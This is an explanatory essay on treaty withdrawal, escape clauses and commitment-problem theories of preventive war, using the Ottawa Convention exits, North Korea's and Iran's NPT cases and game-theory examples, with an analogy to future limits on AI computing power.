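# Treaty withdrawal, escape clauses and the unraveling of agreements when outsiders gain ground

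## What ways out does a treaty give its parties?

A treaty that limits something useful, such as warships, nuclear weapons or landmines, binds only the states that join it. If a capable state stays out, it can keep building what the members have renounced, and its advantage grows for as long as they hold back. A member may eventually decide that it can no longer accept the limit. International law offers it several ways to stop performing, ranging from lawful but slow to quick but legally doubtful, and its choice matters to the states that remain in the treaty.

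The 1997 convention against antipersonnel mines, usually called the Ottawa Convention, is a recent case. Ukraine joined it, but Russia never did. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines after its full-scale invasion in 2022 had created an "asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention. Five other neighbors of Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) withdrew from it. These six were parties, the legal term for states that a treaty binds. Russia was a holdout, meaning a state or company that is able to do what an agreement limits and stays outside it.

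Proposals to limit AI face the same difficulty. Governments might agree to cap the computing power used to train a model, or to keep people in charge of certain decisions, such as the use of weapons. Another government might refuse the cap, or let software decide faster than people can. Restraint puts the parties at a greater disadvantage as the holdout's lead widens, and in AI a lead may change within months. The most common withdrawal clauses require twelve or six months' notice, according to legal scholar Laurence Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. A party to an AI limit could therefore fall behind before its withdrawal took effect, or withdraw early because it expected to fall behind. The holdout may also be a company, which a treaty can restrain only through a state that has power over it.

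### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Most of the rules on joining, keeping and leaving treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. It has 119 parties, but parts of it also apply where the convention itself does not, because they are custom, unwritten law that grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The dam treaty was made before either side had ratified the Vienna Convention, so the judges could apply only those of its rules that were also custom. They found that the articles on breach, impossibility and changed circumstances largely reflected custom.

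A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs the text, and later the state ratifies it by formally declaring to the other states that it consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Some treaties make signature alone binding. Where ratification is also required, Article 18 obliges a state that has signed but not yet ratified only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. The treaty enters into force, meaning that its obligations begin, on the terms set in its text, often once a given number of states have ratified it. If the text sets no such terms, every negotiating state must consent first.

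Once a treaty binds its parties, they must keep it in good faith. This rule, *pacta sunt servanda*, is the oldest in treaty law. Under the Vienna Convention, a government cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty (Article 27), and it can leave or suspend one only by a route that the treaty or the Convention provides (Article 42). These limits are hard on agreements about subjects that keep changing, because treaties tend to "freeze" the law at the moment of their adoption, as Christina Binder observes in *Change and the Law of Treaties*.

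### Six ways to stop performing

Withdrawal, also called denunciation, lets a party leave a treaty lawfully and permanently, as the five states that left the Ottawa Convention did. A state can revoke its notice of withdrawal until the withdrawal takes effect. After that, it has no further obligations under the treaty but remains responsible for what it did before. Unless the text allows otherwise, a state must withdraw from the whole treaty, not just from particular articles. Withdrawal ends a treaty between two states, but a treaty among many normally continues for the remaining parties. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, this is so even if fewer parties remain than were needed to bring the treaty into force.

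A state that suspends a treaty remains a party, and its duties return when the suspension ends. Ukraine chose to suspend the Ottawa Convention in 2025. Article 57 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits suspension if the treaty provides for it or all the parties accept it, and the Ottawa Convention has no suspension clause. Later that year, the Ottawa Convention's parties met and concluded that it does not allow suspension, as Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* recounts.

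An escape clause lets a party set aside some of its obligations, for a reason stated in the treaty, without leaving the treaty. For instance, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 lets a party temporarily raise a tariff it had lowered when a surge of imports seriously injures its producers. Naval treaties between the world wars contained a similar device, the escalator clause, which could raise the limits for all parties when an outsider built too much.

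Some treaties expire. The London naval treaty of 1936 had a fixed term, so a state that wanted to be free of its limits could wait for the treaty to end instead of denouncing it. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the text from which governments negotiated the Vienna Convention, noted that most modern treaties had a short duration, came up for renewal at intervals, or allowed termination on notice.

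Amendment changes the parties' future obligations while keeping the treaty in force. Every party has a right to take part in the negotiation, but under Article 40 the new text normally binds only those that accept it, so two versions of one treaty can operate side by side. This happened in 1996, when governments tightened the mine rules of a 1980 convention on conventional weapons and states that did not accept the stricter text kept the older one. For a party threatened by a holdout, amendment is slow and depends on the agreement of others who may not feel the same threat.

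Finally, a party can stay in the treaty and quietly break its rules. Helfer includes non-compliance among the informal means by which states gain flexibility, and some commentators defend it as a safety valve, but it is unlawful. *Landmines and the War in Ukraine*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at the US Military Academy, discusses reports that Ukraine was already using antipersonnel mines before it announced any suspension. Ukrainian authorities acknowledged the allegation and reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty. Quiet non-compliance spares a state the diplomatic consequences of a formal exit, but its partners can no longer tell how far to trust its commitment.

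### Exit with a clause, and without one

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention contains the basic rule on withdrawal. A party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Many treaties do provide a way. Helfer cites a study of 142 treaties, drawn at random from the United Nations' collection, in which 60 percent had an exit clause. More than half of the security agreements in the sample had none. (Most of the sample was bilateral, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are commoner in treaties with many parties.)

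Some withdrawal clauses let a party leave whenever it likes, while others bar exit for the first few years or allow it only at fixed intervals. A few allow exit only after a particular event. The supreme-interests clauses in arms control treaties, for example, apply when a party judges that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Most clauses do not require a reason. The Ottawa Convention does, along with six months' notice, and under Article 20 a state that is at war when the six months run out must wait until the war ends. In 2025, that condition allowed Finland and Poland, which were at peace, to leave but prevented Ukraine, the only one of the six under attack, from doing so.

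In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the Geneva law professor Robert Kolb considers whether Ukraine could suspend the convention if it could not leave it. One argument relies on the maxim that whoever can do more can do less, so a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend. But the right to suspend would then carry the same conditions as the right to withdraw, and suspension would also have to wait until the war ended.

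When a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that a state may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that may withdraw must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* traces this compromise to a disagreement between two successive rapporteurs of the International Law Commission. Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed in 1957 that treaties without an exit clause should last until all the parties agreed to end them, with exceptions such as alliances and trade agreements. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by kind, and in 1963 put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. The final text contains no such list, but Waldock's draft is still some evidence that an arms limit without an exit clause would bind its parties, and one could make the same case for a limit on AI.

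In 1997, North Korea tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the omission was deliberate, since other human rights treaties of the period had such clauses, and that the rights belonged to the country's people whatever their government did. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the denunciation, but because Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties required the consent of every other party. An explicit ban on withdrawal would settle such disputes in advance, but Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knows of no international instrument that contains one.

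### Cheating by a party and competition from a holdout

A party also has rights when another party breaks the treaty. Article 60 confines them to a material breach, which means either a repudiation that the law does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured one may then invoke the breach to terminate or suspend. In a treaty among many there are three possibilities:

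- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either toward the offender alone or among themselves as well.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any innocent party may suspend its own performance toward everyone, if the breach radically changes the position of every party.

The drafters wrote the third of these with disarmament in mind. A state that has promised many others not to arm cannot rearm against one that cheats without breaking its promise to the rest. But the International Law Commission reasoned that the state may be unable to protect itself if it does nothing. It may therefore suspend the treaty without first getting the other parties' agreement, though Article 65 requires it to notify them and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for objections.

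Article 60 does not help a party when the threat comes from a state that never joined the treaty, though the weapons may be the same and the danger just as great as when a party cheats. A breach requires an obligation, and under Article 34 a treaty creates none for an outside state without its consent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was unlawful, and the way Russia laid mines could break other rules of international law, but Russia could not breach a mine ban it had never accepted. Kolb reaches this conclusion, as does the law professor Duncan Hollis, in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Both add that Article 60 would probably not have helped Ukraine even against a party, because it excludes provisions for the protection of the human person in humanitarian treaties. That exclusion would matter less for a treaty on warships or computing power.

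Neither countermeasures nor necessity lets a party end a treaty because an outsider is gaining ground. The International Court of Justice held in the Danube case that a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act, must respond to an earlier wrongful act by another state, be directed against that state, and be proportionate. A holdout commits no wrongful act by building what it never promised not to build, and a party that exceeds a treaty limit to keep up with it wrongs its own treaty partners. Necessity, the plea that a state had no other way to meet a grave danger, may excuse a failure to perform, but the Court held that it does not end the treaty, and the duty to comply revives when the danger passes.

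### A fundamental change of circumstances

Without a usable clause in the treaty, a state with a holdout to fear is left with Article 62. It restates an old doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus*, under which a treaty holds only while things stand as they did. The International Law Commission feared abuse, since circumstances are always changing, and it framed the rule as a prohibition with a narrow exception. A state must satisfy five conditions:

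1. The change concerns circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty.
2. The change is fundamental.
3. The parties did not foresee it.
4. Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
5. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

A state cannot invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or where its own breach caused the change. If it meets the article's conditions, it may withdraw from the treaty or suspend it. Kolb writes that no international tribunal has found such a change since the Convention entered into force.

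Ukraine's suspension law relied on Article 62, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), and the Foreign Ministry said that nobody could have foreseen the circumstances when Ukraine joined. Hollis finds this hard to sustain, because the negotiators foresaw that a war would tempt states to leave and wrote a rule to stop them, which applies whether or not the enemy is a party. Kolb is more open to the argument, because the test in Article 62 is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have, and Ukraine may have consented on the implied condition that it would not have to fight a mine-laying outsider at a disadvantage. Kolb still concludes that Ukraine could not suspend immediately on its own authority, because it had to notify or consult the other parties first. Hollis's argument about foresight is stronger, since the text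 covers war in general. But the question is still open. When Kolb wrote in April 2026, the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the convention's records, had not addressed Ukraine's Article 62 argument.

The plea would be even weaker if the parties knew when they signed the treaty that a capable state was staying out. They could hardly claim later that they did not foresee that state's progress, though they might claim that they did not foresee its speed. The fifth condition, that the change must transform the extent of the obligation, is a further obstacle. A promise not to build something requires the same abstention however far the outsider has advanced. The outsider's gains make the promise more dangerous to keep, but it is doubtful that they transform the extent of the obligation. States that fear a holdout would be unwise to count on Article 62 and need to settle the terms of a withdrawal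 or escape clause before they ratify.

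## Why include a right to leave, and does it restrain anyone?

Governments write exit clauses because they cannot predict how a treaty will turn out. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) compares such a clause to an insurance policy. A state that fears being trapped in a bad bargain may refuse to join, but it can accept the risk if it can leave without too much harm. Exit clauses should therefore lead more states to ratify, and those states may accept stricter limits than they otherwise would. But each state's partners can leave too, which makes every promise in the treaty less dependable.

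### What the insurance is worth

Suppose a treaty is worth 1 to a state in normal conditions. There is a 10 percent chance that conditions change, perhaps because a holdout acquires the weapon the treaty forbids, and membership is then worth −20. If the state can never leave, the expected value of joining is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it stays out. If it can leave at a loss of 2, which covers the lost benefits of membership and some damage to its reputation, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.7, so it joins. It would join as long as the loss from leaving was below 9.

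Its partners gain a member they would not have had, but there is a 10 percent chance that it will leave. If ten members each have an independent 10 percent chance of leaving, the chance that all of them stay is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. This risk affects how much the partners are willing to do. Suppose a partner must spend 9.5 to close a weapons plant and will gain 10 from the treaty if the first state stays, but nothing if it leaves. If the first state were certain to stay, the partner would close the plant. With a 10 percent chance of departure, the expected gain is only 9, so the partner keeps the plant open. Helfer describes this problem without the arithmetic: states that would prefer to cooperate invest less in a treaty that others may quit. Members may also leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient.

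*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, an economics working paper, finds that in its model the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, and full cooperation is never the best choice. This result and the insurance argument can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because they start from different alternatives. Helfer compares a treaty that states can leave with one that they cannot, which some of them would never sign. The working paper assumes that a government may go back on its word in any case and examines how much to promise at the start. An exit clause may bring in a state that would otherwise have stayed out, while everyone promises less because that state might leave.

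If a state would lose almost nothing by leaving, it will leave over a minor inconvenience, and if it would lose too much, it will not join. Negotiators can adjust this loss through the notice period, since a departing state must keep meeting its obligations until the period ends. In the example, suppose that the loss of 20 builds up evenly over ten years. Twelve months' notice then adds 2 to what the state loses by leaving, and joining is still worth +0.5. But if the whole loss arrives within a year, twelve months' notice gives the state no protection, and the value of joining falls back to −1.1. Three months' notice would limit the loss to 5, plus the original 2, and joining would be worth +0.2. The faster conditions can change, the shorter the notice a cautious state will insist on, and the less warning its partners will get.

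Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made a related argument about escape clauses in 2001, which Helfer summarizes in the chapter on flexibility. They argued that if a state must give something up to use the clause, such as compensation to its trading partners, it will do so only under real pressure and will later return to compliance. The evidence for this is mixed. Parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade invoked its clause on import surges 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but the compensation and retaliation that should have deterred abuse dwindled to almost nothing over that period. Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, and the most frequent users of these provisions include stable democracies, where courts and voters can punish a government that goes too far. Autocracies tend to violate more rights during declared emergencies, including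 some that the treaties never allow them to suspend. The formal conditions seem to work best on governments that already face restraints at home.

### How often states leave, and with how much notice

Withdrawal is less unusual than lawyers once assumed. Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onward, some state left a treaty about every ten days. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member by the end of 2004. The share was higher among older treaties, with exits from 37 of the 265 made between 1945 and 1949. Because so many exits were concentrated in so few treaties, Helfer suspects that a few agreements turn out badly for many of their parties at once.

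These counts give a routine departure the same weight as a crisis. Some of the 1,547 exits were by foreign ministries clearing out obsolete agreements, or by states replacing an old convention with its revised version. The counts also leave out threats, including notices that a state later revoked. The United States, for example, gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, obtained the rule changes it wanted, and revoked the notice before it took effect. Helfer's treaty records rarely include a motive, so they cannot show how often states leave because an outsider is gaining on them.

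Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined the 86 agreements in their sample that had an exit clause, about 60 percent of the total. Of these 86, 24 concerned the environment. They found that parties had to give longer notice before leaving treaties with an "enforcement problem", meaning that each party is tempted to let the others bear the burden. This fits the insurance account, since a sudden departure would do the most harm in those treaties.

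Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, collected notice periods from 619 environmental agreements signed between 1994 and 2014. About 34 percent required exactly twelve months, just over a quarter required less, about 2 percent required more, and about 36 percent stated no period. States were more likely to sign the agreements with the longest notice, which suggests that they value protection from a partner's sudden exit, though the evidence is weak because there were so few such agreements. Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer notice periods like those they have accepted before, which they attribute partly to officials who advise on one treaty after another and grow comfortable with familiar wording. Habit cannot explain everything, since Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit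 Clauses*, cite a later sample of Koremenos's in which more than half the treaties depart from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months.

Omitting the clause does not reliably keep members in either. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, though neither organization's founding treaty gave them an express right to leave. All of them later returned, accepted the organizations' view that they had only paused their participation, and often paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. Helfer notes that lawyers read this as proof that the exits were unlawful, but also concludes that barring withdrawal may not be the best way to secure cooperation.

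### What a supreme-interests clause requires

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has the best-known exit clause in arms control. The treaty recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article X allows any party to leave if it judges that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty," have put its supreme interests at risk.

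The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the Nuclear Ban Treaty) bans nuclear weapons for all its parties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its drafters kept the core of the NPT's withdrawal clause but made leaving slower.

| | NPT, Article X | Nuclear Ban Treaty, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The departing party | The departing party |
| What it must state | The extraordinary events that it regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests | The same |
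| Whom it must notify | All other parties and the UN Security Council | The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records |
| Notice period | Three months | Twelve months |
| Departure during armed conflict | No special rule | The party stays bound until it is no longer in an armed conflict |

The rule on armed conflict resembles the one in the Ottawa Convention that kept Ukraine in while its neighbors left, and it could have the same effect. A party at peace that feared a nuclear-armed neighbor could leave in a year, but not if the neighbor had already attacked it. The drafters accepted this because a ban that lapses in wartime gives no protection when states are most likely to use the weapon. But a state deciding whether to join might conclude that it couldn't use its right to leave when it most needed to.

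The NPT clause has some political weight because a withdrawing state must notify the Security Council. The Council cannot refuse a withdrawal under Article X, but it has separate powers under the UN Charter to act against a threat to peace, and the three months' notice gives it time to decide whether the withdrawal is one. But any of the five permanent members, which are also the NPT's recognized nuclear-weapon states, can veto such action.

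Lawyers disagree about how far other states may question a withdrawing state's reasons. The American lawyer Abram Chayes, whom Helfer quotes on clauses of this kind, held that they let the withdrawing state alone decide whether the events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty's subject, and whether they endanger its supreme interests. On this view, the state gives its reasons as a courtesy, and giving poor ones has no legal consequences. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a law journal note, argues that this discretion has limits, relying on the international lawyer Egon Schwelb. Schwelb accepted that each party interprets the clause for itself but insisted that it must do so in good faith, since the parties cannot have meant to abandon the rule that treaties are binding.

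Schwelb's position is better in law. A state with discretion under a treaty must still perform the treaty in good faith. The International Court of Justice applied that principle in 2008, when it held that France's wide discretion to refuse legal assistance to Djibouti had to be exercised in good faith. The words "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" would also have little purpose if a government could cite anything it liked. The two views differ little in practice, because good faith rules out a pretext but not an honest mistake or an exaggerated fear, and the NPT does not require disputes over withdrawal to go to a court. Ahlström's *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* examines the first two uses of such clauses, by the United States to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and by North Korea to leave the NPT. Ahlström found neither government's reasons persuasive,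 and the duty to give reasons did not restrain either government.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites that North Korea described as military. On March 12 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. It cited joint military exercises by the United States and South Korea, and accused the IAEA of serving American interests. In May the Security Council called on it to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

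The three-month notice period was due to end on June 12. On June 11, after talks with the United States, North Korea announced it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. Its obligations under the treaty had remained in force throughout. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium program and remain in the NPT in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That agreement collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium program and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December.

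On January 10, 2003, North Korea ended what Ahlström calls a ten-year "moratorium" on its withdrawal and declared that it would be out of the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties therefore got one day's warning instead of the three months they were entitled to.

If North Korea could pause its first notice, it left the treaty on January 11, 2003. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no rule for pausing one and resuming it years later. If the pause amounted to a revocation, the notice period had to start again, and North Korea could have left no earlier than April 10. Even that date assumes that the January announcement was a valid notice, with the statement that Article X requires. A stricter view is that North Korea never left, because it was trying to escape the consequences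 of violations it had already committed.

The most convincing interpretation is that the pause revoked the notice. A notice period is meant to give the other parties time to respond, and it could not do so if a state could use all but one day of it and then use the last day a decade later. The parties have never settled the question. At their first meeting after the announcement, in 2003, the chair held on to North Korea's nameplate so that nobody would have to decide whether to put it on the table, and later chairs did the same. This avoids a vote on an issue that divides the parties. Accepting the exit would suggest that a state can violate the treaty and then leave, while rejecting it would mean counting a state that openly builds nuclear weapons as a party.

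The notice period also failed as a warning. The Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April 2003 but could not agree on a response. Ahlström observed that neither North Korea nor the United States had suffered for leaving, and worried that this would lower the threshold for others. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than three years after announcing its withdrawal. It also demanded then that North Korea retract the withdrawal. North Korea was punished heavily for the bomb, but it is hard to find any penalty it faced for the withdrawal itself.

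### Iran's threats to leave

Iran, a party to the NPT since 1970, has so far used the prospect of withdrawal mainly to apply pressure. In January 2020 its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran would leave the treaty if European governments took its nuclear program back to the Security Council. They did so in August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned the following month, but Iran stayed in the treaty.

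Pressure in Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) grew again in 2026 after a further war. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board on September 20, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV. Many lawmakers argued that membership would "bring nothing but losses," wrote John (2026) in *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Deputy speaker Ali Nikzad said parliament would consider the proposal, Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reported on September 29. In mid-November withdrawal was still only a demand. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) covered a senior lawmaker, Qashqavi, who questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks and also spoke of Iran's conditions for resuming diplomacy.

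*مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (Vetogate, Egypt, 2026) shows why threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be more useful to Iran than leaving it. Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, who sponsored a withdrawal bill, argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership had brought Iran only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, of parliament's national security committee, replied that Iran would not leave, citing instructions from higher officials. He thought Iran should withdraw only if it already had a nuclear weapon, and that even announcing or debating an exit could bring further harm.

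This is a sensible calculation for a state in Iran's position. By giving three months' notice, it would warn its enemies that it might be about to build a bomb, before it had one to deter them. Such a notice period can restrain a state by making it fear what others may do before the period ends, but the restraint weakens as the state gets closer to a weapon. North Korea had less to fear because its artillery already threatened Seoul.

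If Iran did give notice, the other parties would find its reasons difficult to dismiss. Military attacks on inspected nuclear sites are extraordinary events, and they plainly relate to the subject of the treaty. The NPT also does not restrain the attacking states in the same way, because Israel never joined and the United States is one of the five recognized nuclear powers. But the IAEA's governing board had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations on June 12, 2025, the day before the first attacks, so the argument would soon turn to what obligations a departing state still has.

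### Making a departing state answer for the past

A state that withdraws from a treaty remains responsible for its past breaches, including any during the notice period. Helfer sees this rule as a deterrent to leaving in order to break the treaty's rules the next day. It deters very little without enforcement, and since 2003 governments have looked for ways to enforce it.

The Security Council took up several of their ideas in Resolution 1887 of 2009. It affirmed that a state that leaves the NPT remains responsible for earlier violations, and promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear material and equipment to reserve the right to demand their return, along with any bomb-usable material produced with them, if the buyer left its inspection agreement or the IAEA found it in breach. The NPT's parties discussed similar measures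 at their 2010 review conference but did not adopt them as binding rules. Many non-aligned countries objected that Article X gives them a sovereign right to withdraw, and that attaching penalties to it would in effect amend the treaty.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, proposed that the Council go further and decide the consequences in advance. Under a standing resolution, withdrawal by a state already found in breach would count as a threat to peace, and everything it had built as a party would stay under inspection. This would spare the Council from having to start negotiating after a notice arrived, when the departing state's friends would be looking for reasons to delay. But the five permanent members would first have to agree to the rule, knowing that it might one day apply to an ally.

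A duty to return equipment covers only what a supplier provided. North Korea produced its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, and Iran makes its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. No supplier could reclaim these, and neither country could hand back the knowledge its scientists gained while it was a party to the treaty.

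## Why would a state leave before a rival pulls ahead?

The Ottawa Convention does not let a party leave while it is at war. The five neighbors of Russia that left therefore had to do so early to be sure of getting out, rather than wait until Russia threatened them more directly.

Political scientists have studied a more violent version of this choice, in which a state attacks a rival now because it expects the rival to be stronger later. They trace such attacks to a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a bargain to war, but the bargain fails because one state cannot trust its rival to keep it once the rival is stronger. Only part of this theory of war applies to treaties.

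### Why a bargain can fail when both sides want it

War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should leave each better off than fighting would. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), examined why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that governments seeking better terms hide their strength and resolve, and so misjudge each other. The other, which applies even when governments know everything about each other, is that no higher authority can enforce a settlement that one of them may later have good reason to break.

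Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalizes this second reason. In its model, two states divide a benefit that arrives every year, such as the income from a disputed territory. They can agree on this year's division but cannot bind themselves to future ones. Either state can instead fight, which destroys a share *d* of the benefit and gives the winner the rest permanently.

Suppose *d* is 0.2, and the rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war this year but a 70 percent chance from next year on. Both states are patient, so one year's income matters little compared with the income from all later years. Each amount below is a share of the long-run total.

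1. If the states fight this year, the declining state can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the rising state 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to 0.80, so peace would give them another 0.20 to share. A division of 0.55 to the declining state and 0.45 to the rising one is better than war for both.
2. Next year the rising state could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war, so it would no longer accept 0.45. The most it can credibly promise the declining state is the remainder, 0.44.
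3. The declining state compares 0.48 from fighting now with at most 0.44 from waiting, and attacks.

If the rising state's chance of winning went up only to 50 percent, it could expect 0.40 from a war next year and could credibly promise the declining state up to 0.60. The declining state would then have no reason to attack.

Powell's general condition for the bargain to fail is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

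M₁(t) is what the rising state can secure by force at time t, and M₂(t) is what the declining state can secure. B is the present value of all current and future benefits, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to next year's benefits relative to this year's. Bargaining fails when the left side, which measures how far power shifts in one period, is larger than the right side, which is the surplus the states gain by agreeing.

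If states are patient and the rival's chance of winning rises once, by *D*, the condition for the bargain to break down reduces to D(1 − d) > d. When *d* is 0.2, the bargain breaks down if the rise is larger than 0.25. A rise of 0.3 makes the left side 0.24, which is more than 0.2, but a rise of 0.1 makes it only 0.08.

In Fearon's account, a declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect its rival ever to attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, it would have had little reason to keep its word. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the First World War by itself.

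### Preventive and preemptive motives

A state with a preventive motive, like the declining state above, acts because its position will be worse later, while a state with a preemptive motive acts because whoever moves first has an advantage. Fearon compares the second case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can rely on a truce without a sheriff.

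Powell showed that the same condition covers both motives. A state that does not attack gives the other a chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f* and being attacked lowers it by *f*, no settlement between patient states can last when 2f(1 − d) > d. With *d* at 0.2, this happens only if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it strikes second.

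Fearon doubts that such a large first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking in July 1914, but they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. A smaller first-strike advantage still leaves fewer settlements that both sides would keep, which makes a miscalculation more dangerous. Preventive motives seem to be more common. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

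A treaty's notice period affects the two motives differently. A party with a preemptive motive fears that a partner will leave first and get a head start. If the treaty requires twelve months' notice and the party gives notice a week after its partner does, the head start is only a week. But a notice period doesn't slow a holdout. It delays only the party that wants to respond to the holdout, so a party with a preventive motive has a reason to announce its withdrawal sooner.

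### Slow shifts and sudden jumps

Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. Powell's condition might suggest that slow shifts are safe because it covers only one period at a time.

In the earlier example, suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 40 to 70 percent in three yearly steps of ten points, none large enough on its own to break the bargain, and both states value next year's income at 99 percent of this year's. The first three years then account for about 3 percent of the total. Even if the rising state handed over all the income from those years, the declining state would get only 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.44, or about 0.46 of the total. The declining state attacks because it can expect 0.48 from fighting at once.

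If the same rise took thirty years, the income from those years would be about 26 percent of the total. The rising state could offer its rival as much as 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.44, or about 0.59, and they could avoid war. A slow shift is safer because the rising state has longer to pay compensation before its promises lose their value. A bargain therefore fails whenever a step meets Powell's condition, but it can also fail when no single step does.

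More hopefully, Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, proved that states can avoid war even when they bargain over sources of power, such as territory, as long as small transfers change the odds of victory only slightly. A state that gives up a little land is weaker in the next round and may have to give up more, which may give it a reason to fight over the first demand. War is avoided because, in each round, the state making demands asks for the most its rival would give up without fighting.

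A state that makes concessions to avoid war can still be ruined. If a little extra territory greatly improves the odds of victory, the initially weaker state loses everything, or nearly everything, in stages. If extra territory matters less, the concessions lead to a stable balance. A party to an arms limit could be ruined in the same way if it tolerated each small gain by a holdout because no single gain justified leaving the agreement.

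The result also depends on power not jumping suddenly. Gaining a mountain pass may give a state a large military advantage all at once, and so may acquiring a first nuclear weapon, an example from Thomas Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011). Powell showed that how large a jump must be to cause war depends on who sets the terms. If the dissatisfied state does, a jump of any size can be enough when both states are patient. If its opponent does, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), which is again 25 points when *d* is 0.2. Chadefaux added that Fearon's peaceful outcome assumes both states care equally about the future. A rising state that cares mostly about the present may refuse to give up enough now to satisfy a more patient rival.

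### Why the rising state might hold back

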